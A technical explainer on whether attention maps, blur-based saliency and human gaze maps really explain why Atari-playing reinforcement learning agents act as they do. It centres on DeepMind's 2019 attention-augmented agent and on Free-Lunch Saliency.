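# Attention maps and human gaze as explanations of what reinforcement learning agents do

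## Agents that act from images, and how to ask what they look at

Some artificial agents choose their actions from images. A game-playing program turns the screen image into a joystick movement, and a robot arm's controller turns camera pictures into motor commands. Each does this with a neural network made of many learned, unlabeled numbers. To find out why an agent acted as it did, researchers often use heat maps that mark the parts of the image it relied on. Some build agents that produce these maps as they run. Others record where people look during the same task, then compare the agent with the people or train it to attend to the same places. Both approaches raise the question of whether a map of what an agent attends to explains why it acted.

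### Policies, rewards and Atari games

An agent's policy is the function that turns what it observes into an action. In this field the policy is nearly always a neural network, and there are two main ways to train one. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts by trial and error without being told which actions are correct, and the training procedure adjusts the network to increase the total numerical reward the agent receives over time. In imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, the network learns from recordings of a human demonstrator to predict the action the person took in each situation. The network comes to depend on whatever helped it earn reward or predict the demonstrator's actions, and neither method by itself requires it to use the cues a person would use.

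The usual test bed is the Atari 2600, a 1970s home games console that researchers now run as software. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) presented the first deep network to learn control directly from raw pixels by reinforcement learning. The reward was the change in the game score. Using one design for all seven games tested, the network beat every earlier learning method on six and an expert human player on three. This was a surprise, because games researchers had widely thought neural networks too slow and too inaccurate to be useful, as Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play*. A 2015 successor played 49 games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Atari also suits the study of explanations because a person can name nearly everything on the screen. The claim that an agent relies on the ball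 has a clearer meaning than the claim that it relies on a particular patch of texture.

The 2013 network outputs one number for each available action (there are 4 to 18 actions, depending on the game), which estimates the future reward if the agent takes that action now. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Many later agents output action probabilities instead.

### How a network turns a screen into a grid

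These networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small learned filters across the image, and each filter gives a high value where the local pattern matches it. Mnih and colleagues shrink and crop the screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stack the last four frames, since a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. Their first layer moves 16 filters, each 8 pixels square, across the image in steps of 4 pixels, which produces a 20 by 20 grid with 16 numbers in each cell. The second layer moves 32 filters, each 4 cells square, across that grid in steps of 2 cells, which produces a 9 by 9 grid with 32 numbers, or features, in each cell.

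Each of those 81 cells summarises a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, and neighbouring patches overlap by 12 pixels. The network mixes the cells together only after this stage, and then computes its outputs. The grid therefore keeps the layout of the screen, and anyone who can assign a number to each cell can draw those numbers over the picture as a heat map. The map will be coarse, however, and in Pong a single patch can easily hold both the ball and the edge of a paddle.

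### Attention weights inside the network

One way to get a number for each cell is to build the network so that it computes one. An attention layer gives every cell i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights that are positive and add up to one:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

It then multiplies each cell's features fᵢ by the cell's weight and passes only the sum, Σ wᵢfᵢ, to the rest of the network. This is soft attention, in which every location contributes something. Hard attention passes on a few locations and discards the rest. In both cases, the attention map is the set of weights, read directly from the network. An Atari agent that DeepMind published in 2019 receives the screen only through attention layers. Ordinary agents have no such layer, and Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that adding one means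 changing the design and training again.

A cell's weight is its share of the blend, which is not the same as its influence on the action. If one cell has a weight of 0.9 and a feature value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a feature value of 5, the first contributes 0.09 to the sum and the second contributes 0.5. Later layers may also make no use of some features, however much weight their cell received.

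### Saliency from outside the network

A researcher can make a saliency map of a trained network without a special layer by measuring how much the network's output depends on each part of the image. The method that needs the least computation takes the derivative of the output with respect to every pixel. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found these maps hard to read, because the change that affects the output most is often one that no real image would show. The alternative is to remove information from one part of the image and measure how the output changes. Covering that part with a grey square works poorly because the square adds new edges and a new colour.

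Greydanus and colleagues chose to blur. Let I be the current frame, A a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M a mask that is close to one at the point (i, j) and fades smoothly to zero around it, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The altered frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. It matches the original everywhere except near (i, j), where it goes soft. If the ball is there, its pixels smear out and its position becomes uncertain. The saliency of the point is half the squared change in the policy's output:

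S(i, j) = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

Here z is the logits, the raw scores for each action before the network converts them into probabilities. The agents in this study also had a memory of earlier frames, and the blur changed only the current one. The researchers repeated the measurement at every fifth pixel in each direction, which required 256 blurred versions of each 80 by 80 pixel frame. They made a second map in the same way for the network's estimate of future reward, and the two maps often highlight different objects.

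For example, if the logits for up, stay and down are (2, 0.5, −1) and blurring the ball changes them to (1, 1, −1), the saliency there is ½(1² + 0.5² + 0²) = 0.625. Saliency measures the size of the change but not its direction, so the map cannot show whether the ball was a reason for or against going up. If blurring another spot raised all three logits by exactly 1, its saliency would be 1.5, more than double the ball's, but the action probabilities would not change, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they produced sharper maps.

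The method did pick out cues that they had planted in the frame, so it can find a real dependence. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) raises a more basic worry. A local blur changes pixels without changing the state of the game, and the game never produces such an image. The network's response to the blurred image may not be a good guide to its response when the ball really is somewhere else.

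### What gaze records and what it leaves out

People can supply a map too. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026) explain in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* that the human eye resolves fine detail only at the fovea, a spot at the centre of the retina that covers a few degrees of the visual field. To inspect an object, a person has to point the fovea at it. The eyes do this in rapid jumps, called saccades, and stay relatively still between them, in periods called fixations. They move about three times a second, according to *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search*, and vision is strongly suppressed during each jump.

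An eye tracker records gaze as a list of points. To make a gaze map, researchers usually spread each fixation over a small area with a bell-shaped blur. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) uses a blur with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle to account for the width of the fovea and the tracker's error.

Such maps are attractive as a guide to a task because people look mostly at the things the task involves. In one recording that Beatson and colleagues reproduce, a person making a peanut butter sandwich looks at almost nothing but the jar, the knife, the bread and the hands. But people also take in things they are not looking at. Psychologists call attention overt when the eyes or head turn towards its object and covert when it shifts while they stay still. *Visual attention* (Woodman, 2026) describes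 what may be the earliest demonstration of covert attention. The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz looked into a dark wooden box, kept his gaze fixed, directed his attention to one region and lit the box for an instant with a spark. He could make out the objects in that region but not the others.

Naber, Savva and colleagues (2026) tracked shifts of covert attention in *Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm*. They asked volunteers to stare at the centre of a screen while shifting attention between two places about 11 degrees apart. They flashed small probes along the way and measured how strongly the pupil contracted, because it contracts more when the probe falls where the person is attending. They roughly estimated that attention left the starting place about 120 milliseconds after the cue and arrived about 280 milliseconds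 after it. The eyes drifted by less than 0.3 degrees, so an eye tracker alone would have registered almost none of this shift.

Outside the laboratory, gaze and attention usually move together. Poth (2024), in *Paying attention*, notes that covert attention is already at the target just before the eyes jump to it, and *Studying visual search without an eye tracker* treats fixations as a generally reasonable indicator of what people attend to. But a player can also hold a few objects in memory between glances, or follow them in peripheral vision. Guo and colleagues observe that people playing Atari games rarely look at their own character, yet they must know where it is to steer it. An empty patch on a gaze map is therefore weak evidence that the patch did not matter.

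Guo and colleagues conclude that a human fixation is sufficient, though not necessary, to show that a feature is important. Calling it sufficient overstates the evidence. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of eye-tracking research, warns that a fixation does not establish why the person looked or whether the information was useful. In one study it covers, viewers looked longer at machine-written subtitles than at professional ones and scored lower on comprehension.

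### Putting a number on agreement

Researchers mostly use two measures to compare an agent's map P with a human map Q. One is the correlation coefficient (CC), which is the covariance of the two maps divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the maps rise and fall together. Marking a place that people ignored lowers CC as much as missing a place they looked at.

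KL divergence treats them differently. With both maps scaled to add up to one, it is

KL = Σ Q ln(Q / P)

where the sum runs over all locations. Zero means that the maps are identical, and larger is worse. Each term carries the human value Q as a multiplier, so a location counts heavily only if people looked there. Take a picture with three regions and a human map of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). An agent with the map (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) spreads itself too widely but still favours the right region:

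0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.33

An agent with the map (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) has nearly missed what the person was looking at:

0.8 ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 2.07

Almost all of the 2.07 comes from the first term, which corresponds to the neglected region. CC is 1 for the diffuse agent and −0.5 for the other. The diffuse agent gets a perfect score because uniformly stretching or shifting the values does not change CC, and 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 is a flattened copy of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1.

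Guo and colleagues report KL alongside CC because of covert attention. An agent that draws on something outside the person's gaze may be using what the person had in memory, and it would be wrong to mark it down for that. But vague maps score well on KL. Bylinskii and colleagues scored simple baselines on 300 photographs, each with the fixations of 39 viewers. A uniform map, which contains no information, had a KL of 2.09, where lower is better. A single viewer's gaze map had a KL of 6.19, because one person's fixations leave large areas at zero. The order reversed under CC, with 0 for the uniform map and 0.53 for the viewer's map. A map that marked the centre of every photograph reached a CC of 0.38, since people tend to look at the middle. These figures come from people viewing photographs freely and will not carry over exactly to games, but they are a reason to distrust either measure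 on its own.

### Weight, dependence and explanation

Suppose a heat map over a game of Pong is bright on the ball. This could mean that the agent's attention layer put most of its weight there. It could also mean that the action depended on the ball, so changing the ball would have changed the move. Or it might mean that the ball explains the move, for example that the paddle went up because the ball was heading for the top corner. People easily move from one of these claims to the next, but each needs its own evidence.

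An attention map shows how much weight the network gave a region, because the map consists of those weights. Showing that behaviour depends on the region takes an intervention, a deliberate change to the image, the game or the network to see whether behaviour changes. Blur-based saliency is built from small interventions, so it already gives some evidence of dependence, within the limits of what a blur can imitate. An explanation needs more evidence, because it also says what role the region played.

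Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the agent's saliency map was bright on its own paddle and nearly dark everywhere else, including on the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited the game's predictability to beat this one opponent. They may well be right, but they made the map by blurring only the current frame, and the agent had a memory, so it could also have been following the ball from earlier frames. The map looks the same in both cases. Deflecting the ball in mid-flight and watching how the paddle moves would help distinguish them.

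Research on language systems uses two terms to separate these matters. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. A map is faithful to the degree that it shows what caused the agent's output, and plausible to the degree that it looks sensible to a person. A map can easily have one quality without the other. The Pong map with the dark ball looks wrong to anyone who has played the game, but it may still be faithful.

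Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They extend the point to any answer key that people supply, which would include a gaze map. A high CC between an agent's map and human gaze therefore makes the map more plausible but does not show that it is faithful. The same is true if designers trained the agent's attention to match gaze, since the training itself produces the resemblance. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models with a built-in explanation, including those with attention layers, writing that the interpretability of such a model "is merely a claim that needs to be verified". One common check is erasure, in which removing the regions that the map ranks highest should change the decision, while removing the lowest-ranked regions should not.

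Heat maps cannot show everything people want from an explanation. They rest on the assumption that each part of the image contributes on its own, but in Pong the useful quantity is the gap between ball and paddle, which colouring the two objects cannot express. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, add that an agent acting over time may have goals and plans behind a move, while a saliency map accounts for one decision at one moment. They favour explanations that state what would have had to be different for the agent to choose another action. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful a given map is for a particular model and particular inputs.

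## An Atari agent that sees the screen only through attention

An attention map is more likely to be faithful if the network has no other view of the picture. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), Mott, Zoran and colleagues at DeepMind built an Atari agent on this principle. At every step, the part of the network that chooses the action receives four short summaries of the screen. Each summary is a weighted sum over a grid of locations, and its weights form an attention map. The researchers write in their abstract that the design allows "direct observation of the information used by the agent" to select its actions. Later they concede that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making". How much the maps explain depends on the details of the network.

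### Two forerunners

Five years earlier, Mnih, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind had tried a stricter approach, called hard attention. In *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014), they trained a network that receives only a small window of an image at a time and chooses where to put the window next. A jump from one window to another has no derivative, so they trained the choice of window by trial and error, making a choice more likely if a better-than-expected reward followed it. One test was a toy game called Catch, with a one-pixel ball, a two-pixel paddle and a 24-by-24-pixel screen. The sharpest part of the window was 6 pixels square. The best network caught the ball about 85% of the time. It learned to track the ball near the bottom of the screen, although it was rewarded only for catching it.

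In 2015 Ivan Sorokin and colleagues added attention to DeepMind's Atari network, in both soft and hard versions, along with a memory of earlier frames. 5vision's *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (2016), the group's own summary, reports that the soft version's best average score on the submarine game Seaquest was 7,263 points, compared with 1,284 for the ordinary network. But on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the soft version scored 11 points and the ordinary network 241. A version with memory but no attention scored 72 on Breakout, so attention explains only part of the drop.

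### From a frame to keys and values

Mott and colleagues' agent receives one colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels at a time. Convolutional layers turn the frame into a grid 27 cells high and 20 cells wide. (The main text mentions three of these layers and the appendix lists two; two are enough to produce a grid of this size.) The filters have the same sizes and steps as in the 2013 Atari network, so each cell again summarises a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, and neighbouring patches start 8 pixels apart.

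The agent receives only one frame at a time, so detecting movement requires memory, which the next layer, a convolutional LSTM, provides. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and learns which to keep and which to overwrite. A convolutional LSTM arranges these numbers in a grid and updates each cell using the 3 by 3 block of cells around it. The layer outputs 128 numbers for each cell. Mott and colleagues call the layers up to and including this one the vision core.

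The agent then splits each cell's 128 numbers into a key of 8, which determines how much weight the cell gets, and a value of 120, which is the content the cell passes on. It also attaches 64 fixed numbers to both, which encode the cell's position on the screen, so a key has 72 numbers and a value has 184.

### Queries, weights and answers

A second LSTM, an ordinary one with 256 units, does the deciding. Before it receives anything about the current frame, a small three-layer network reads the state in which the previous step left it and computes four queries of 72 numbers each. Every query drives one attention head, which is a separate copy of the steps that follow. For a query q, the head gives cell i a score by multiplying the query and the cell's key kᵢ number by number and adding up the products:

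sᵢ = Σₗ qₗ kᵢₗ

The rest is ordinary soft attention. The head takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials over all 540 cells to get the weight wᵢ. It then multiplies each cell's value vᵢ by its weight and adds up the results. The answer, a = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, has 184 numbers.

Suppose the grid has only four cells and one head's scores are (2, 0, 0, −1). The exponentials are 7.39, 1, 1 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 9.76, gives weights of about 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04. Suppose also that one of the value channels is 1 where there is an enemy and 0 elsewhere. That channel of the answer is 0.76 if the only enemy is in the first cell, but 0.04 if it is in the last cell, where it will have little effect on the rest of the network.

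A small two-layer network takes in the four answers, the four queries, the agent's previous action and its previous reward, and passes its output to the deciding LSTM. The agent uses the LSTM's output to compute the probability of each action and an estimate of future reward. Every step is differentiable, so training can adjust them all together to increase reward, without anyone labeling which parts of the screen matter.

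Mott and colleagues describe this kind of attention as top-down, because the queries come from the agent's memory and do not depend directly on the frame. The frame can affect a map only through the keys. When an enemy suddenly appears, it gets weight at that step only if its key matches a query the agent had already formed.

The sum is a severe bottleneck. The grid holds 64,800 numbers of content (540 cells with 120 each), while the four answers together hold 480, along with 256 numbers about position. Any weight a head puts on irrelevant cells dilutes the content of the relevant ones, so training should tend to produce concentrated maps.

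### Keeping track of position

Adding up the cells also destroys their order. If two cells exchanged their contents and their weights, the sum would be the same, and an agent that received only the sum could not tell whether the ball was on the left or the right. The 64 position numbers, which the researchers call the spatial basis, solve this. Each is a product of two waves, one running down the grid and one across it. For the cell in row i and column j of a grid with h rows and w columns, a typical one is

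S = cos(πui / h) × cos(πvj / w)

where u and v set how quickly the waves oscillate. The agent uses four cosine-like (even) and four sine-like (odd) waves in each direction, and the 8 × 8 combinations make 64 channels.

If the four cells from the example are arranged in a row as columns 0 to 3, one slow wave, cos(πj / 4), has the values 1, 0.71, 0 and −0.71 across them. With most of the weight on the first cell, the weighted sum is 0.80. If the object moves to the third cell, so that the scores are (0, 0, 2, −1), the sum falls to 0.15. The answer now includes a number that changes with the object's position, and adding waves of different lengths locates the object more precisely. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) found that summing over space lowered their own attention agent's game scores. They mentioned the spatial basis as a remedy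 but had not tried it.

The keys also include the position numbers, so every score is the sum of a content term and a position term. A query with zeros in its position channels would find a certain kind of object wherever it was, and the agent could then read the object's location from the answer. A query with zeros in its content channels would select a fixed place, and the agent could read from the answer what was there. Mott and colleagues call these "what" and "where" queries. A query can also combine the two, such as one for enemies in the top left corner.

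### How well it played

The researchers trained a separate agent for each of 57 Atari games and reported human-normalised scores, on which 0% corresponds to random play and 100% to a human player. The attention agent had a median score of 407.1% and a mean of 1,649.0%. The feedforward baseline, an agent without memory or attention, had a median of 284.5% and a mean of 1,479.5%. These results were competitive in 2019, and they are now of interest mainly as evidence that the bottleneck did not ruin the agent's play.

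These scores do not show that attention improved the agent's performance. Both baselines used a deeper convolutional network than the attention agent and lacked its convolutional LSTM, so the agents differ in several ways. The other baseline, which had an ordinary LSTM, had a median score of only 45.0%. It scored 2.0% on Pong, where both other agents scored 118.1%, which suggests that its training failed on some games.

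The attention agent also failed on some games. It scored 12.3% on Chopper Command, against 5,885.2% for the feedforward baseline, and 2.1% on Battle Zone, against 151.9%, although Battle Zone was one of the six games on which the researchers had tuned the training settings. NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, later published a report in which a referee found this puzzling, since an agent with soft attention could always spread its weight evenly. Equal weights would still compress the grid into a few hundred numbers, however, so the result is less puzzling than it seems. Another referee asked whether the maps gave any hint of why the agent failed on games like Chopper Command. This was a good question to ask about a method for explaining behaviour, but the published paper does not address it.

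To test whether it matters that the queries come from memory, Mott and colleagues trained two more agents on seven games. One learned its queries during training and kept them fixed during play. The other had no queries and weighted each cell by the length of its key (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In both agents, the vision core alone determines how the maps change from frame to frame, which the researchers call bottom-up attention. The scores were as follows.

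| Game | Queries from memory | Fixed queries | Length of key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |

The median was 541.1% with queries from memory and about 275% for each of the alternatives. The paper reports significant drops on six of the seven games, but its table supports only five, because the three agents score about the same on Enduro.

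On Seaquest, the agent with fixed queries scored far higher than the agent with queries from memory. Mott and colleagues suggest that enemies in Seaquest appear in such a regular pattern that the agent has little need for sequential decisions. That would explain the high score with fixed queries, but not why the agent without queries, which is also bottom-up, scored only 49.4%. The agent with queries from memory scored 546.5% on Seaquest in the main set of results, about nineteen times its score in this comparison, while its scores on the other six games differ far less between the two sets. The outcome on Seaquest may therefore depend heavily on chance differences between training runs.

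What made the difference in the other games is also somewhat uncertain. A NeurIPS referee pointed out that queries from memory, unlike the fixed ones, can both reflect the state of play and change over time. The referee proposed an agent whose attention changes on a fixed schedule, regardless of the state of play. In the meta-review, NeurIPS asked the researchers to add some of the suggested experiments, but the published comparison has only the two bottom-up agents.

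Few independent checks of these numbers exist. Lovering (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the agent for a NeurIPS challenge on reproducing published work. Lovering's page describes the architecture and links to the code but gives no scores. It shows that someone outside DeepMind could build the agent from the paper's description, but not whether the rebuilt agent plays the same way or produces the same attention maps.

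### Behaviours that the researchers saw in the maps

The researchers view a map by laying it over the frame, so that cells with high weight appear bright and the rest dark. In most games the bright areas cover the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the score display. The researchers think the score helps the network estimate future reward, which it also has to do.

In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, two maze games, the bright area stretches out from the player's character along the corridors. Mott and colleagues interpret this as the agent scanning possible paths for ghosts or enemies. They report that when there is a ghost on the path, the bright area moves to another path or the character takes a different route. They classify this behaviour as forward planning.

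They call another pattern a trip wire. In Space Invaders, a bright spot moves with the player's ship on each side, and when a bullet crosses one of these spots, the ship moves away from it. In Breakout, the attention weight is at first spread loosely around the ball. Once the ball passes a certain point, the weight contracts to a spot on its path, and when the ball reaches that spot, the paddle moves towards it.

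Trip wires are the best argument for building attention into an agent, because a saliency map would probably miss them. A trip wire often lies over empty background, and blurring a patch of uniform colour doesn't change it. The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues would therefore give the patch a saliency of zero, even if the agent were relying on the patch being empty. Mott and colleagues say more generally in their introduction that a saliency map cannot reveal a decision based on something absent from the frame.

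For the racing game Enduro, they also coloured the maps to show whether content or position was responsible for the weight. They subtracted the position term of each cell's score from the content term. A cell is fully red if the difference is above ln 10, which corresponds to a tenfold difference in weight, and fully blue if it is below −ln 10. Cells with less weight are fainter. One head scans the horizon using both content and position, and turns red as it begins to track an approaching car. Another is mostly blue and covers the road just ahead of the player, like a trip wire that moves with the car. A third is mostly red and follows the player's car and the score.

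These colours can mislead, because adding the same amount to every cell's score can change the colours without changing the weights. Suppose that two cells have content terms of 5 and 5 and position terms of 0 and 2. The content terms are equal, so the second cell's weight of 0.88 is due to position alone. Yet the content terms exceed the position terms by 5 and 3, both above 2.3, so the method colours both cells red, wrongly marking content as the main influence. Subtracting each term's average over the grid before comparing the terms would avoid this.

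All of these readings claim more than the attention weights show. A bright corridor shows that the agent took in the contents of the corridor. Planning would also require it to compare possible futures, and a simpler rule, such as turning back whenever there is a ghost in a bright cell, could produce the same picture. The trip-wire reading is easier to test. If it is correct, the agent should not dodge a bullet that stops just short of the bright spot, and should dodge at once if a bullet appears directly on it. Mott and colleagues ran no such test, and Atrey and colleagues list the path-scanning, trip-wire and what-or-where claims among those that no experiment supports. The patterns are also clearer in some games than in others. Pham and Cangelosi (2025) used the agent as a baseline for their own in *Pay Attention to What and Where?* and judged that in most games some of its maps were displaced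 from the objects or hard to understand.

### A fish, a blur and a cut-off

Mott and colleagues ran three checks on whether the maps can be trusted in general. In one, they pasted an extra fish into the picture in Seaquest, where fish are enemies. It came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in the real game. The agent put attention weight on the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish was only in the image, not in the game itself, so the shot could not destroy it. The agent then turned back and fired again.

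One NeurIPS referee called this experiment extremely convincing. By changing the picture, the researchers showed that the agent's moves depended on the fish and were not a memorised routine, which observation alone could not have shown. They also wanted to show that what the agent attends to directly influences its actions, but they did not manipulate the attention itself. The fish altered both the attention map and the moves, which would also happen if the map were a side effect. They did not test an agent without attention for comparison, and they show a single sequence without saying how often the agent reacted this way. A closer test would leave the fish on the screen, set the attention weights on its cells to zero, and check whether the agent still fired.

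They also checked the attention maps against blur-based saliency maps of the same agent. They let the agent play for more than 200 frames, then fed it the last frame repeatedly, with a blur at a different point each time. They measured changes in the action probabilities instead of the logits that Greydanus and colleagues had used, which avoided counting shifts that affect all actions equally. In Ms. Pac-Man, the saliency map corresponded well with the attention maps. It also showed which of the agent's outputs each area affected, which attention maps cannot show. Blurring the area that one head covered mainly changed the choice of action, while blurring the longer paths that another head covered changed the estimate of future reward. By contrast, the feedforward baseline's estimate of future reward depended mostly on the score display.

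The architecture makes much of this agreement inevitable, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. The queries do not depend on the current frame. A blur at one point can affect only the cells whose patches include it and, through the 3 by 3 layer, their immediate neighbours. If all four heads give those cells almost no weight, the answers can hardly change unless the blur itself makes the heads give them more. Dark areas of the attention maps therefore have to be mostly dark in the saliency map too. Blurring the bright areas could have had no effect, so the effect it did have is evidence that the agent used something it read there. The comparison is also by eye, with no numerical measure of agreement.

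The last check changes the attention itself. Soft attention never gives a cell exactly zero weight, so the agent might gather a good deal of information from hundreds of cells that look black on the map. To rule this out, the researchers set every weight below a tenth of the head's largest weight to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to one. In the four-cell example, the cut-off is 0.076, so the cell with a weight of 0.04 drops to zero and the other three rise to about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

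They ran the agent 15 times with the cut-off and 15 times without it in each of four games. Its score with the cut-off, as a percentage of its score without it, was 88% (±11 points) in Breakout, 89% (±13) in Ms. Pac-Man, 116% (±29) in Seaquest and 98% (±12) in Space Invaders. They conclude that performance does not degrade. A loss of a fifth in Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man is within the margins, but a large loss is unlikely, and an agent that relied on the dark areas would have had one.

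This supports reading the maps by eye, at least for heads with sharp peaks. We learn less from the check when a head is diffuse. If a head spreads its weight almost evenly, nearly every cell is above a tenth of the maximum, so the cut-off removes almost nothing. Such a head can still pass on specific information. Suppose one value channel is 0.9 in the cell with the ball and 0 everywhere else. With equal weights on all 540 cells, the answer in that channel is 0.9 / 540, or about 0.0017. This number is small, but it is above zero only when there is a ball, and later layers can scale it up. The agent could then respond to the ball even though the map was a uniform grey. Mott and colleagues remark that a general query need not lose information if the network distributes it across channels.

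### What a bright cell may contain

Reading a map as a picture of what the agent uses assumes that each cell contains information about the part of the screen beneath it. Neither the three checks nor the layer sizes in the appendix guarantee this.

The convolutional layers compute each cell from a patch of 20 by 20 pixels. At every step, the convolutional LSTM then combines each cell with its neighbours, using their values from the previous step as well. Traces of an object can therefore reach the adjacent cells at the step when it appears, and can spread one cell further with each later step. Five steps after the object appears, they can be six cells away in every direction. A single cell can then draw on a square about 116 pixels wide, on a screen that is 160 pixels across. The greatest distance, from the top row of the grid to the bottom row, is 26 cells, so after about 25 steps any cell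 may hold information from anywhere on the screen.

Twenty-five steps last less than two seconds of play, because the agent holds each action for four frames and an Atari shows 60 frames a second. Training processes play in stretches of 50 steps, which is long enough to reinforce a 25-step route if the route helps the agent score.

In Seaquest, for example, the vision core could learn to pass information about an enemy fish on the left from cell to cell until it reached the player's submarine, where a head was already putting its weight. The submarine would be bright on the map and the fish dark, even though the agent turned and fired because of the fish. Nothing in the paper shows that the agent does this. It can put weight on the fish directly, as it did with the pasted one, so it may gain little from relaying the information. But the reward does not discourage relaying, and an agent with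 four heads and a dozen objects to follow might well benefit from collecting information about several of them in one place.

None of the checks would have caught it. The agent would have shot at the pasted fish whichever way the information travelled. The blur changed only the last frame, in which information can move by no more than one cell, so it could not reveal information that had started moving in earlier frames. The cut-off removed the dark cells but left the contents of the bright ones unchanged, including any information that had come from other cells.

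The LSTM that chooses actions is a second way for information to bypass the current attention map. It may choose an action because of an answer it received many steps earlier, when the maps were bright in different places. For example, the agent may turn because of a ghost it noticed a second ago. The previous action and reward also enter at every step without passing through attention. In Breakout, the agent can learn from a reward that the ball has just hit a brick, without having put any weight on the bricks. The screen affects the decision only through the attention weights, as the researchers intended, but those include the weights from every earlier step of the episode.

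Two experiments that Mott and colleagues do not report would reduce this doubt. In the first, researchers would hide an object in every frame over a long stretch of play, instead of blurring it only in the last frame, and compare the effect on the agent's moves with the attention weight that the object's cells had received. In the second, they would train the agent with a recurrent layer whose filters cover a single cell. Each cell's memory would then cover only its own 20 by 20 pixels, so a bright cell would mean that the agent was drawing on information from that part of the screen.

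## Simpler and stricter attention layers in game-playing agents

The maps of the 2019 DeepMind agent are open to doubt because a bright cell may hold information from another part of the screen, and a dark cell still passes on a little of its content. Other researchers have built attention layers that are simpler than DeepMind's or stricter about what they let through, and the maps from these layers support different conclusions.

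### A small layer in a standard agent

Nikulin and colleagues took the network that DeepMind had used for 49 Atari games in 2015 and changed as little as possible. Their extra layer, called Free-Lunch Saliency, sits between the last convolutional layer and the layers that choose the action. It computes a score sᵢ for each cell of the grid from the features of that cell and its neighbours, turns the score into a weight, and multiplies the cell's features by the weight:

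aᵢ = ln(1 + exp(sᵢ))

The weights are always positive but need not add up to one, because the layer does not divide them by their total. A high weight in one place therefore does not lower the weights elsewhere.

In the main version, called Sparse, the weighted cells go on to the next layer separately instead of being added together. This preserves their positions but makes the map less reliable. In the DeepMind agent, all cells go into one sum, so a cell with a weight of 0.01 is at a large disadvantage to a cell with a weight of 1. In the Sparse agent, the next layer has its own learned numbers for every cell, and nothing in the training prevents it from multiplying the dim cell by 100 and restoring it completely. Comparing the brightness of two cells is therefore risky, but a change in one cell's brightness from frame to frame still means that the layer is passing on more or less of it.

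The map is also coarse. The 2015 network has one more convolutional layer than the 2013 network, which leaves a grid of only 7 by 7 cells. Each cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it, covers 36 by 36 pixels of an 84 by 84 screen. Nikulin and colleagues draw the map by filling each receptive field with a brightness proportional to the cell's weight and adding up the overlapping squares, so one bright cell lights up almost a fifth of the screen. Even with equal weights, the centre of the map would be 25 times as bright as the corners, because a central pixel lies in 25 receptive fields and a corner pixel in only one.

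A second version, Dense, has convolutional layers with smaller receptive fields and smaller steps, and its maps are much crisper. But its grid is so large that the agent fits in a graphics card's memory only if it sums the weighted cells, as the DeepMind agent does. For each design and game, the researchers trained five agents and had each play 8,192 times. The average scores were as follows.

| Game | Standard agent | Sparse | Sparse with summing | Dense with summing |
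|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

The Sparse agent scored about as well as the standard one, which is the "free lunch" in the paper's title. Its high average on Space Invaders is not good evidence of an improvement, because the standard deviation is 13,230. The Dense agent did worse on most games. However, on every game except Beam Rider, it scored about as well as a Sparse agent that used summing, so most of the loss seems to come from the summing rather than the small receptive fields.

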